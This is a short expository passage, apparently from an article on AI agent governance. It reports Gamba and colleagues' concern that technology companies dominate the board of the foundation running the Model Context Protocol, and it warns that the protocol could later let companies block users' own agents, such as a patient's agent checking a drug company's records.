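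A personal filter AI that sells no advertising would avoid this conflict, but it would still depend on other companies' software. Many AI agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared technical standard. Gamba and colleagues report that technology companies fill the governing board of the foundation that now runs the protocol, and that user organizations have no formal role. They compare this to Google setting the rules for Chrome's ad blockers, but they think the protocol is still new enough for users and the public to change how it develops. If the protocol later let companies block other people's agents, a patient's AI could be unable to check a drug company's records, even if it were completely loyal to the patient.
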